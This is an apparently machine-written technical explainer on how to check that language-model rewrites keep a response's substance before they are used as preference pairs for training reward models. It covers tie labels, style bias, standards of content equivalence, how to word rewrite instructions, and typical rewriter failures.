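# Checking that language-model rewrites preserve content before they enter preference data

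## Why preference data includes rewritten responses

Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt a person or language model judged better. Developers use large collections of these comparisons to shape how a chatbot answers. Some of the responses are rewrites, made by a language model that changed the length, formatting or tone of an existing response. Developers add rewrites to keep models from mistaking style for quality. This method depends on preserving the substance of the original response, but a language model asked to shorten an answer can also drop a warning or change a number.

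### Reward models and preference pairs

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score for how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train another language model or to select among its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training adjusts the other model towards responses that score well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes a simpler procedure, rejection sampling, in which a model writes completions, the reward model ranks them, and developers fine-tune on the top ones. With both methods, the model being trained tends to pick up quirks in the scores.

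The training material for a reward model is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label for which is better or for a tie. To get from labels to scores, developers usually rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r is the score, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the formula gives A a 0.82 probability of winning. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so it is 0.20 if the annotator chose A and 1.70 if the annotator chose B. Training changes the model's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs, which raises the scores of winners relative to losers.

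Only the gap between the two scores matters, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different scoring functions therefore explain the same preference data, and that a purely stylistic feature can be indistinguishable in those data from one that matters.

A related method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), doesn't use a separate reward model. It fits the language model directly to the pairs using the same formula, so each response's score is implicit in the probability the model assigns it. Much of the theory about style comes from work on DPO.

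### Style as a shortcut

A preference label records which of two responses won, but not why. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes training as compressing a many-sided judgement into a single comparison, from which the model may learn to favour longer or politer responses. If winning responses also tend to have bullet points, a model can lower its loss by giving higher scores to responses with bullet points.

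In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in the Skywork collection, which was used to train several widely used open reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response had list-style structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj et al. then built pairs that differed mainly in one feature and compared reward models' preferences with people's. Averaged over length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, the presence of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. A modest bias in the data can therefore become a larger one in the model. List formatting was an exception to the gap between models and people, since both liked it about equally.

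A reward model that relies on style can misjudge responses when style favors the worse one, as in the Hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model in the standard way and measured 91.3% accuracy on the Easy part and 41.3% on the Hard part, where random guessing would get 50%. *SteerRM* (2026) also notes that many reward models are close to random on the Hard part.

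More data of the same kind will not fix this. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) proved this for a simplified, log-linear model trained with DPO in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They found two ways a style feature can gain weight. If winners have more of the feature on average, the model picks it up from the first training step. A feature that is no more common among winners can still gain weight if it varies together with something that does make responses better. Both effects depend on the distribution the data come from, so a larger sample does not remove them. Rebalancing the existing pairs may not fix the problem either. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), an early study of length in reward models, evened out the length differences between winners and losers, but strong length correlations remained on one of its datasets.

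A pair that differs only in style works on the problem directly. Give it a tie label, and training can use the average of the losses for the two possible winners:

tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where Δ is the gap between the two scores

With a gap of 1.5 the tie loss is 0.95, and it falls to its minimum of 0.69 when the gap is zero. Training therefore pulls the two scores together, and since the responses share their substance, it has to shrink the weights on style to do so. In the idealised model of Moya and colleagues, if ties make up a quarter of the data and the variance of style is five times as large in ties as in ordinary pairs, the weight on style falls to at most 37.5% of its former size.

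They also tried the idea on a language model that chose between hotels. Features such as lobby size correlated with good value in training, and the test reversed that correlation. Adding ties raised accuracy on the reversed test from 64.2% to 86.7% and left ordinary accuracy at about 92%. This is good evidence for the principle, though the researchers could make sure the two options in each tie were nearly equal because they built them from hotel attributes with known values, which ordinary prose lacks.

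### Three uses of a rewrite

For example, a prompt asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One response recommends ten minutes and then cold water, and another recommends four minutes. Annotators preferred the ten-minute answer.

A developer can have a rewriter (the language model that produces the new version) turn the ten-minute answer into a bulleted list, and then pair the list with the original as a tie. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested ties of this kind, made by paraphrase, with the tie loss above. Moya and colleagues instead name one response the winner at random, so that they can train on ties without changing the loss. The randomness is essential because the pairs would introduce a bias of their own if the rewritten version always won.

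The bulleted list can also replace the original response and inherit its label. The original beat the four-minute answer, so the list should too. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied this idea to ratings instead of pairwise labels. They had a language model paraphrase every response in a rated dataset, then trained a reward model to give each paraphrase its original's rating. They also tried penalising the squared difference between the two scores, which is another way to treat the responses as tied. Liu and colleagues also replace the chosen response with a neutral-style version and leave the rejected one unchanged, but they use the new pair only to set the original pair's weight in training, not as a labelled example. The original pair counts for less when the swap changes the score gap a good deal.

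Bharadwaj and colleagues use rewrites as rejected responses. They start from pairs in which neither response shows the unwanted feature, have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it, and keep the original chosen response. In the egg example, GPT-4o would add a paragraph of culinary jargon to the four-minute answer, and the plain ten-minute answer would still be preferred. Because the jargon is in the rejected response, the new pair offsets the bias toward jargon in the ordinary data.

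### The assumption behind the labels

However a developer uses a rewrite, the label comes from the original response, and nobody judges the new text. The label is sound if the rewriter changed the style but not the substance.

Moya and colleagues state the general principle as an invariance assumption that human preferences do not change if style features change while the features that make a response good stay fixed. They acknowledge that this is partly a decision about what a model ought to be sensitive to, since annotators may well respond to style. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets a similarly limited aim for length, which may matter in general but should not affect how equally correct answers score relative to each other.

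Rewriting adds a factual assumption about each text. If the bulleted list omits the cold water, the tie may be false. If it gives the boiling time as one minute, the inherited win is false. When a rewrite is meant to lose, the dangerous error is an improvement. If the rewriter corrects four minutes to ten, a good answer is labeled as bad. A change for the worse leaves the label true, but the pair is then weaker evidence about style because the content helps explain the loss.

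Researchers who use rewrites know about this weakness. Srivastava and colleagues warn that paraphrasing may inadvertently change content. Their main method creates ties without rewriting, by pairing two existing responses with an unrelated question that neither helps to answer. Wu and colleagues concede that they could not strictly guarantee that their paraphrases were equivalent, though the paraphrases looked reasonable in small manual checks. In the comments on *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a LessWrong post about the hotel work, someone replying accepts that ties cannot take a model beyond the best available judgement of whether two responses are equally good. Moya and colleagues themselves list constructing ties systematically at scale as an open problem.

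Developers who want to change a fact and keep the style have the reverse problem. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains reward models for responses about images, and creates its negatives by making simple string edits to the original human response. It avoids model-written negatives because they differ from the original in author, length and style as well as in the fact, and the reward model learns all of those differences.

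A check on a rewrite must establish that none of the differences between the two texts makes one a better answer to the prompt than the other. The styles can differ, since the pair is made to show a difference in style. An accidental second change of style, such as a warmer tone in a text that was only supposed to get shorter, leaves a tie label true but makes it less clear which feature the pair is about. A change in what the response claims, advises or does can make the label false. The two texts need not be exactly equal in quality, since Moya and colleagues expect near-ties to work about as well. The check has to catch differences large enough to matter, which requires a definition of what counts as the same content. Confirming that the intended change took place is also useful, because a near-copy of the original passes any test of content and adds almost nothing to training.

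### From source response to accepted pair

In order, the possible stages are these:

1. Choose a source response from existing preference data and a target attribute, the stylistic property to change. *BiasReducer* (2026) names length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and hedging among the features that sway reward models.
2. Decide what has to stay the same.
3. Prompt the rewriter and collect its new version.
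4. Screen out plain failures with similarity scores, trained filters or fixed rules. Liu and colleagues, who make their edits by rule, require that numbers survive in mathematics and code.
5. Compare what the two texts state, either by testing entailment (whether a reader who accepts one text must accept the other) or by going through the facts one at a time.
6. Ask a model judge, a language model with instructions to compare the content of the two texts. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), a related pipeline for training model judges, an auditing model reads every synthetic pair in both orders and has to reach the same verdict each time. A pair that fails goes back for regeneration, and after a set number of attempts the pipeline abandons the item.
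7. Rewrite the rewrite back towards the original style, so that both members of the pair carry the rewriter's side effects. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for their test pairs.
8. Have people read a sample of the surviving pairs and estimate how many errors remain.
9. Attach the label and accept the pair into the training data.

Developers choose among the checks in steps 4 to 8, and the order can vary.

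Some pipelines then select among the accepted pairs. Srivastava and colleagues keep those on which a baseline reward model is unsure or wrong. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) keep the ties to which a trained model gives the largest score gap, because training on a tie that already has equal scores changes nothing. On a hotel task with reversed correlations, training on 500 ties chosen this way raised accuracy to 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 chosen at random. A program made those ties by swapping irrelevant fields in a hotel's profile, so none could be false. When a language model writes the ties, a large gap might also come from a rewriting error, so selecting by gap could pick faulty pairs along with useful ones.

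## What has to stay the same in a rewrite

A pipeline can only catch a rewriting error if its developers have decided what counts as one. Here is an invented example. The prompt asks how to take ibuprofen safely, and the original response is:

> Take ibuprofen with food. Do not take more than 1,200 mg a day unless a doctor tells you to.

Asked for a friendlier tone, the rewriter returns:

> Have your ibuprofen with a meal, and take 1,200 mg a day.

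The rewrite keeps every number but presents a limit as the dose to take. Someone whose headache would have gone after one 400 mg tablet might now take three. The rewrite also omits the exception for a doctor's advice.

Few people would call that the same content. Other rewrites are harder to classify, because "the same content" can mean any of three things:

- Same claims: each text entails the other, so a reader who accepts either must accept both. An instruction counts as a claim about what the reader should do.
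- Same answer: both texts give the person who wrote the prompt what they asked for, though minor details may differ.
- Same quality: a competent reader would rate the two texts equally good as responses to the prompt.

### Three standards

*Propaganda AI* (2025), which compares chatbots' responses, states the claims standard as a formula: r₁ ≡ r₂ if and only if r₁ ⇒ r₂ and r₂ ⇒ r₁. Both directions are necessary, as *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) explains for mathematical statements. A strictly stronger rewrite still entails the original, so testing only that direction misses the change. Testing only whether the original entails the rewrite misses a weaker rewrite. If the rewriter had returned only "Take ibuprofen with food," the original would entail the rewrite, and only testing whether the rewrite entails the original would expose the missing limit. The rewrite that turns the limit into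 a dose fails both tests, because a limit of 1,200 mg doesn't entail an instruction to take 1,200 mg, nor does the instruction entail the limit.

The claims standard is stricter than the ordinary meaning of "paraphrase". In a corpus described in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), annotators labelled sentence pairs for paraphrase and entailment. In 64% of the pairs they called paraphrases, each sentence entailed the other. In 28%, only one sentence entailed the other, and in 8%, neither did. So a developer who asks for a paraphrase may get an ordinary one that fails this standard.

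*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) defines when one answer can replace another. The new answer must contain at least the same relevant information, without adding anything misleading or much that is superfluous. Relevance depends on the question. "Secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question was which teachers are retiring, but "rain" can't replace "infrequent rain" as a description of Californian weather. People applied this definition consistently, with two randomly chosen ratings of the same pair of answers agreeing 92% of the time. Those were short answers drawn from Wikipedia, though, and a page of advice has more details for raters to disagree about.

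The definition is deliberately one-sided and gives full credit to an answer that improves on the original. For a question about which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" in place of "HIV/AIDS". Two answers are the same only if the definition holds in both directions.

*BALAR* (2026) uses a looser rule for puzzles with a hidden explanation. Two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other, because the unmatched part is often a minor detail. That makes sense for puzzles, but for the ibuprofen prompt, "Take ibuprofen with food" would count as a match even though it omits the limit, which matters to someone who asked about safety.

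Responses can differ in their claims and answers and still be equally good. If a prompt asks for two animals that live in the ocean, "dolphin and shark" and "whale and octopus" are equally good responses that share no claims. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) describes such responses as adequate but semantically distinct. Responses can also make identical claims and differ in quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports an experiment in which a GPT-4 response pasted three times in a row won less than half of its comparisons with the original.

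| Original | Rewrite | Same claims? | Same answer? | Same quality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not take more than 1,200 mg a day | Take 1,200 mg a day | No | No | No |
| The capital of France is Paris | It's Paris, on the Seine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dolphin and shark | Whale and octopus | No | No | Yes |
| Any good response | The same text three times | Yes | Yes | No |

### Which standard each label needs

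Whether a preference label is true depends only on quality, meaning the rating q that a competent reader would give. Labeling the rewrite and the original a tie, or copying the original's rating to the rewrite, requires q(rewrite) ≈ q(original). If the rewrite replaces the original in an existing comparison, a win is still correct if q(rewrite) ≥ q(original), and a loss is still correct if q(rewrite) ≤ q(original). The ibuprofen rewrite is worse than the original, so a tie would be false and an inherited win might be false, but an inherited loss would still be correct.

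Checking quality directly means judging the new text, which copying a label was meant to avoid. The judge may also be swayed by the style that the pair is supposed to neutralise. Comparing claims or answers avoids these problems, but linking the result back to quality requires the invariance assumption. Srivastava and colleagues put this assumption in causal terms, stating that the true reward depends only on the prompt and on "causal" attributes of the response, such as factuality and relevance.

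The assumption isn't always right. The triple-pasted response is one exception, and Wu and colleagues give another. Putting a response in quotation marks keeps its meaning but could justify a lower score for style. When they test reward models, they therefore apply the change to both responses in a pair and require only that the better one still score higher. This is the least demanding condition, but it can't be used to compare an original with its rewrite.

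For a tie, applying the answer standard in both directions is probably best. Requiring identical claims would also protect content, but it would discard many sound pairs. For an inherited win, one direction is enough, because the rewrite only has to be able to replace the original. An inherited loss needs the reverse check, that the rewrite has gained nothing relevant. In each case, the new style must also be one a reader would tolerate.

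Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, need a stricter content check because they use rewrites to decide which response to label as better. They take pairs in which a reference reward model prefers the longer response, and ask GPT-4o-mini for versions of both responses that differ in length but keep the meaning. If more than half of these versions reverse the reward model's choice, they classify the pair as length-biased, which happened for 23,651 of 49,861 pairs. They then pair the rewritten version of the preferred response with the other response, and label the other response as better. If shortening the preferred response removed the fact that made it better, the reward model would be right to switch, the pair would be wrongly classified as length-biased, and the new label would teach the model that the fuller original was worse.

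### Attributes that carry content

All three standards assume that a rewriter can change the style and leave the rest alone, but this is barely possible for some attributes. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) describes an attempt to split the numerical representations of headlines into content and style parts. It did not work very well, because the style part mostly captured grammatical structure.

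Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their five target attributes with short answers to a question about the health benefits of exercise. The examples are meant to show the styles, but they also differ in other ways.

| Target attribute | Original answer | What the rewrite does to the substance |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Better heart health, stronger muscles, less stress | Adds "at least 30 minutes daily", examples of aerobic exercise and the hormone cortisol; benefits become things people "may" experience |
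| List structure | Better heart health, stronger bones, improved mood | Keeps the same three benefits |
| Jargon | Healthy blood pressure and body weight | Adds the breakdown of fat in fat cells; healthy weight becomes "BMI normalization" |
| Agreement with the user | Multiple benefits, shown by research | Praises the question, drops the reference to research and says exercise aligns "perfectly" with good health |
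| Vagueness | Less visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and diabetes risk | Removes the mechanism and lists weight, body composition, health and well-being |

Only the list keeps the same claims. These illustrations don't show how often real rewrites drift, but they make it easier to see why each attribute is difficult.

Lengthening a response means adding either information or padding. Added information changes the claims, and a reader who wanted to know how much exercise to do may well prefer the longer answer. Padding preserves the claims but makes the response worse. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* found that the amount of information in a response affects how often it wins, so some of the preference for length is deserved. Kim and colleagues try to separate length from content by the kind of edit. They treat adding filler or repeating a sentence as changing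 only length, and removing a detail as changing content. They acknowledge that their method assumes the two can be cleanly separated. Cutting filler from a wordy response is probably safer than lengthening a concise one, since the rewriter doesn't have to invent anything.

A rewrite should preserve hedges because they can be part of the claim. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026), drawing on Ken Hyland's studies of academic prose, argues that words such as "may" and "suggests" can be "claim-defining rather than ornamental". Belem, Wu and colleagues give an example in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026). A radiology report offered chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but a language model's paraphrase stated it as the explanation, which could lead a clinician to start treating the wrong disease. Some researchers do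 treat hedging as tone. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) counts it as a bias when model judges mark an answer down for expressing uncertainty, because the judges should be looking at correctness.

Whether a rewrite must keep a hedge can depend on the sentence. "I think it's Paris" and "It's Paris" give the same answer to a question with a settled answer. When the evidence is uncertain, the hedge expresses that uncertainty and has to stay. Entailment does not distinguish the two cases. "X causes Y" entails "X may cause Y", but not the other way round.

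Readers notice hedges. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five annotators rated how confident sentences sounded on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated a date introduced with "If I recall correctly, it might have been" at 45 to 65, and one introduced with "I'm positive" at 85 to 95. Smaller shifts are harder to agree on. When Belem and colleagues asked people which of two texts was more certain, Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Bulian and colleagues measured agreement of 0.84 for their answer standard. The tasks are very different, but a rule that certainty must not change will be difficult to enforce, even with human checkers.

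Jargon compresses information, so replacing "weight control" with "adipocyte lipolysis" adds a biological process that the original never mentioned. Plain language, in turn, may have no exact equivalent for a technical term. *PERCS* (2025), a project on medical summaries for different readers, instructs its expert annotators to look for synonyms that change the medical meaning. *PlainMedScale* (2026) argues that plain language has to reshape content as well as remove difficult words. In its corpus of medical texts, the simplest versions lose terminological precision but keep the core information. Such a version could meet the answer standard and fail the claims standard. Whether it has the same quality as the original depends on the reader, because a cardiologist and a patient would rate it differently.

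Making a response vaguer probably changes its content as well as its style. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat vagueness as a bias and tell GPT-4o to touch on more aspects of the topic without giving enough detail about them. Kim and colleagues instead count specificity, like factuality, as part of the content that must stay fixed. Their classification seems better here. A vague rewrite is reasonable as the losing response in a preference pair, because it is worse, but it should never be in a pair labeled as a tie.

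Praising a user and agreeing with them are two behaviours that need separating. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) use the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5. A model that replies "You are brilliant" has added praise, but if it also says the answer is 5, it has changed its answer. They found that the two behaviours have distinct representations inside several language models, and that strengthening one has little effect on the other. A model can praise someone while disagreeing, or agree without praise, as Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Praise*.

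A rewriter can therefore add or remove praise without changing the answer, though the length will usually change because, as *The Granularity Gap* (2026) puts it, "praise takes words". But when the user has stated an opinion, changing how much the response agrees can change the answer too. Bharadwaj and colleagues use prompts such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" and instruct GPT-4o to make the response more agreeable, for example by validating the user's perspective. If the response defended modern art, following that instruction would mean weakening or reversing its position.

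### What the human raters judged

The experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues is a useful test of how much these entanglements matter. They collected 100 prompts for each of the five attributes. The prompts for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Another 100 prompts expressed opinions, and the vagueness prompts asked about language-processing research. GPT-4o wrote a response to each prompt, rewrote it to strengthen the attribute, then rewrote that version to reverse the change and make the comparison text. This produced 500 triples, each with a prompt and two responses. Three people judged each triple, and the majority decided.

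The researchers measured skew, which is how often reward models or people favour the version with more of the attribute, and miscalibration, which is how often a reward model's choice differs from the human majority's. For length, skew was 60.1% for the reward models and 33.7% for people. For jargon, it was 47.5% for the models and 20.9% for people. Fine-tuning the models on pairs in which the losing response had been rewritten reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5% and hardly changed accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench.

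Results varied widely around the average. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement. The 95% confidence intervals exclude zero change only for vagueness and jargon. The reward models' preference for lists was already close to people's, so training them to penalize lists moved them further from it.

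The largest gain came on the attribute whose rewrites remove the most substance. A reward model could have achieved this by learning to score specific information higher, without becoming less sensitive to style. That would be welcome, but style pairs are meant to teach invariance to style.

The human judgements don't show which of these happened. Raters saw the prompt and both responses and chose the one they preferred, or "Tie". For vagueness, the raters were the researchers. The paper's appendices don't mention asking anyone whether the two responses made the same claims or gave the same answer, and the training recipe has no content check between rewriting and fine-tuning.

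A preference for one response could reflect its style or an accidental change in its content. Agreement among raters doesn't show which, and on some attributes they didn't agree much. After removing ties and three-way splits, 458 of the 500 triples had a majority preference. The published agreement rate for length, 71.9%, implies that the raters were unanimous on only about 16% of the remaining pairs, whereas three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time. (Some of the dissenting votes may have been ties.) The implied figure for vagueness is about 57%. The human preference on length is therefore a fairly noisy target, and it is weak evidence about whether the longer texts had the same content.

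### Code, mathematics and refusals

A small edit usually makes little difference in prose, but it can determine whether a program is correct. One of the coding prompts used by Wu and colleagues asks for a function that keeps only the integers in a list. The rejected response builds the filtered list correctly, then returns the original list instead. Changing one word in the last line would fix it. Their automatic "minification" renames variables and removes spaces, which makes the code look quite different but doesn't change what it does.

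For code, the equivalent of the claims standard is that the rewrite must produce the same output as the original for every input the prompt allows. A rewrite that meets this standard can still differ in quality from the original. Minified code, for example, is harder to read, which matters if someone has to maintain it. Wu and colleagues minify both responses, so neither gains an advantage. Labelling a readable program and its minified version a tie would teach the reward model to ignore readability.

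Format and substance are easier to separate in mathematical answers. In the benchmark that Wu and colleagues started from, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. Swapping these formats doesn't change the mathematics, but it could reduce a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Style pairs should remove this reliance on format. The rewriter must still copy the final value exactly and keep every condition attached to it. Changing "at least 2" to "more than 2", for example, excludes 2 itself, which may be the case the problem was about.

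Refusals are hard to check because they contain few claims to compare. The check also has to compare how far each response complies with the user's request, including any partial help. For example, a safety prompt in the same benchmark asks for a roofer's passport number. Suppose the original response declines, and a rewriter asked for a warmer tone keeps the refusal word for word but adds a suggestion about where to find such numbers. The rewrite now helps with a request that the original declined. The opposite error can happen when a rewriter shortens a legitimate answer about medicines and keeps only the advice to see a doctor.

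## How the rewrites are generated

Once developers have decided what must stay the same, they usually give a language model a few lines of instruction to preserve it. The result depends on the wording of those instructions, which response the developers give the model, and what they do with its output.

### Choosing the response and the attribute

The planned label largely determines which response to rewrite. A rewrite that is supposed to lose is made from the rejected response, as in the work of Bharadwaj and colleagues and in *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system that describes in words what a reward model seems to reward. When Srivastava and colleagues want the substance to change, they have a model improve a rejected answer or worsen a chosen one, one attribute at a time. If the planned label is a tie, either response can be rewritten.

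If the rewritten text is always on the same side of a preference pair, any habit of the rewriter can help predict the label. For example, if every rewrite is a rejected response, a rewriter that corrects spelling while adding jargon could train the reward model to penalize correct spelling. Rewriting some chosen responses as well weakens this correlation. Liu and colleagues, who edit by rule instead of using a free-form rewriter, edit only chosen responses and list this among their limitations.

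The attribute also has to apply to the response. Before rewriting, Bharadwaj and colleagues label both responses for the target attribute. They measure length automatically and ask GPT-4o about lists, jargon and vagueness. They also ask it whether the user requested a list. Turning a requested list into prose makes the answer worse, so a label calling the two versions a tie would be false.

Naming the attribute to change is hard. In *RATE*, a method for measuring what reward models respond to, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) compare an instruction to make a response "more helpful" with one that adds "providing additional relevant information or clarification". The added phrase makes the instruction clearer, but it also changes what the rewriter alters. They regard some ambiguity as unavoidable and recommend generating rewrites, reading them and adjusting the instruction until the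 results look right. By contrast, He and colleagues work with narrower behaviours that a small edit could add or remove, such as answering the question before giving background.

### An instruction, line by line

Suppose the source is the ibuprofen answer and the target attribute is a warmer tone. An instruction might read:

The model is instructed to rewrite each answer in a warmer, more conversational tone while keeping its length and layout about the same. It must keep every claim, piece of advice, limit and condition, as well as words such as "may" that show how certain a claim is. It must copy numbers, names, quotations and code exactly, and must not correct mistakes, add information or leave anything out. If the answer asks a question, the model must reword the question and not reply to it. If the tone cannot change without changing the content, the model must return only the word NONE.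 Otherwise, it must return only the rewritten answer.

Line 1 names a single attribute and describes it, because "a better tone" could also mean a more formal one.

Line 2 lists what to preserve. Published instructions are often vaguer. Reber and colleagues tell the rewriter to "change *nothing* else", and Bharadwaj and colleagues use the same words for length and structure. No rewriter could change a text's length and literally nothing else. For adding jargon, vagueness and agreement, Bharadwaj and colleagues don't tell the rewriter to preserve anything, although these attributes are among the hardest to separate from content.

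The best evidence that an instruction to preserve the original helps comes from code. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the minimal repair for each. They measured excess editing as the share of the code that a model changed minus the share that the minimal repair changes. The excess averaged 0.195 with a plain request to fix the function and 0.131 with the added words "but keep as much of the original code as possible". It fell in all 50 model settings they tried, and the share of repairs that worked rose by 2.3 percentage points. Such an instruction is therefore well worth including, though about two thirds of the unnecessary editing remained.

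*The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) notes that models asked to correct grammar without a limit on their edits routinely make stylistic changes too.

Line 3 covers details that a program can check later. Line 4, the rule against fixing mistakes, matters most for a rewrite that is meant to lose the comparison, since correcting an error could make its label wrong. He et al. have a similar rule, but in one of their examples the rewriter was supposed to add only a mention of the source to the answer "FM system" and also corrected the singular to a plural, returning "According to the statement, FM systems."

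Line 5 is meant to prevent a second change of style. Line 8 keeps remarks such as "Here is a warmer version" out of the training data.

Reusing rewrite instructions written for another purpose can be risky. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses a template with the instruction to "positively change the semantic meaning" of a response, because the template is meant to improve the response. A developer who reused it with "friendliness" as the attribute would be asking the model to change the content.

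### When the rewriter misreads the task

Lines 6 and 7 are meant to prevent failures that Reber and colleagues describe in their appendix. They used GPT-4o to rewrite responses, some of which were questions, such as a chatbot asking a user to clarify something. GPT-4o often answered these questions instead of rewriting them, so Reber and colleagues added two sentences to the instruction, telling the model not to answer a question and to rewrite it like any other text.

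Some cases still got through. The appendix includes the extra sentences for length but not for sentiment, and one of its sentiment samples shows the same failure. In the original response, the assistant says it doesn't understand and asks what the user means by "task rabbit". The positive version begins "Certainly!" and explains that Task Rabbit is a service for finding help with tasks. Labeling this pair a tie would train a reward model to score asking for clarification and answering equally.

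The other failure came from an attribute that did not apply. A user had asked how to fold clothes uniformly, and the response was a question about whether the clothes should always be the same size or perfectly square. This question has no sentiment. GPT-4o made it positive and then negative again, and the final version included the phrases "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues dealt with this by reading samples and using only datasets in which the attribute was consistently well defined, rather than by improving the wording. Line 7 instead lets the rewriter decline a single response, and He and colleagues' instructions include a similar option. A model may decline too rarely, so reading samples is still necessary.

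GPT-4o also corrected typos in nearly every rewrite, despite the instruction to change nothing else. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each text a second time, so that both versions have the corrections.

Developers also have to decide whether the rewriter sees the user's prompt. Bharadwaj and colleagues always include it. The prompt helps with short answers, since "four" could be a number of minutes or of eggs, and it shows which details matter. But it also gives the model a question to answer, and a rewriter that sees both the question about eggs and the answer "four minutes" may correct the answer. Withholding the prompt is probably safer when the response makes sense alone. Otherwise, it should help to put clear markers around the prompt and the response, as He and colleagues do.

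Even when the prompt is left out, the rewriter may reply to the text instead of editing it. In another of Reber and colleagues' samples, GPT-4o was asked to make "There are pills and talking" more helpful, and it responded by asking what the user needed help with.

### Candidates and the first check

Reber and colleagues rewrote 25,000 film reviews twice each for roughly $60, or about a tenth of a cent per rewrite, so a developer can afford several candidates for each response. To prepare training data for some of their repair models, Zhu and colleagues sampled eight repairs per program, discarded those that failed the tests and ranked the others by their distance from the known repair. Prose has no test suite or known best rewrite, so a developer would have to use content checks instead of tests and measure distance from the original. The developer should check the target attribute before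 ranking the candidates, because otherwise the one with the smallest edit will often be a near-copy of the original.

Generating more candidates also gives errors more chances to pass the content check. Suppose a response is so hard to rewrite that every version changes its substance, and the check misses one such change in ten. A single version would pass 10% of the time, but with eight independent versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If the check rejects most versions of a response, it is better to drop the response than to keep a version that passed.

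Each rewrite should start from the original text, not from the previous rewrite. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found that frontier models corrupted an average of 25% of a document's content over 20 successive interactions, and that the errors compounded.

A word count is enough to check a target attribute such as length, and a short program can find bullet points, but tone and jargon usually need a model's judgement. He et al. make a second call to GPT-4o, which sees the chosen response and the rewritten rejected response in random order. It judges which has better substance and whether each has the target attribute. They keep the pair only if the chosen response is still better and only the rewrite has the attribute.

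This check removes many pairs. For one reward model, He and colleagues list six superficial attributes and sampled 500 pairs for each, which would make 3,000. After this check and a length filter, 775 remained. Not every removed pair was a rewriting failure, since a pair also fails if the chosen response already has the attribute. The check doesn't compare the rewrite with its original, so it suits rewrites meant to be the rejected response but is not enough for pairs meant to be ties.

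Bharadwaj and colleagues describe no check on the attribute after rewriting. To make the comparison texts for structure, GPT-4o was supposed to remove the structure it had added, but the appendix gives the same instruction for this step as for removing agreement with the user. This is probably a copying error in the appendix. If GPT-4o really received that instruction, many of the "unstructured" texts would have kept their lists, which a check would have exposed.

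### Free rewriting and localized editing

With the instruction above, the rewriter regenerates the whole answer, so any sentence can change. Localized editing starts by finding the words responsible for the attribute. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025) ask a model to identify those words, then ask it to concentrate its edits around them. In their example, a student wants to pass a chemistry exam and the response is "Revise bonding types and practise with a friend." To make it less helpful, the model changes "bonding types" to "some things" and leaves the rest. This edit deliberately changes the substance, but the same two steps can be used for style.

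He and colleagues add a filter before rewriting. They take two responses to the same prompt and a behaviour that might explain why a reward model scores one higher. A model judges whether each response shows the behaviour and copies up to five short phrases as evidence. If the behaviour is not clearly stronger in the higher-scoring response, they discard it. Otherwise, the rewriter adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response or removes it from the higher-scoring one, keeping its edits near the evidence phrases. It can edit more widely when removing a behaviour, because style may be spread across the whole response.

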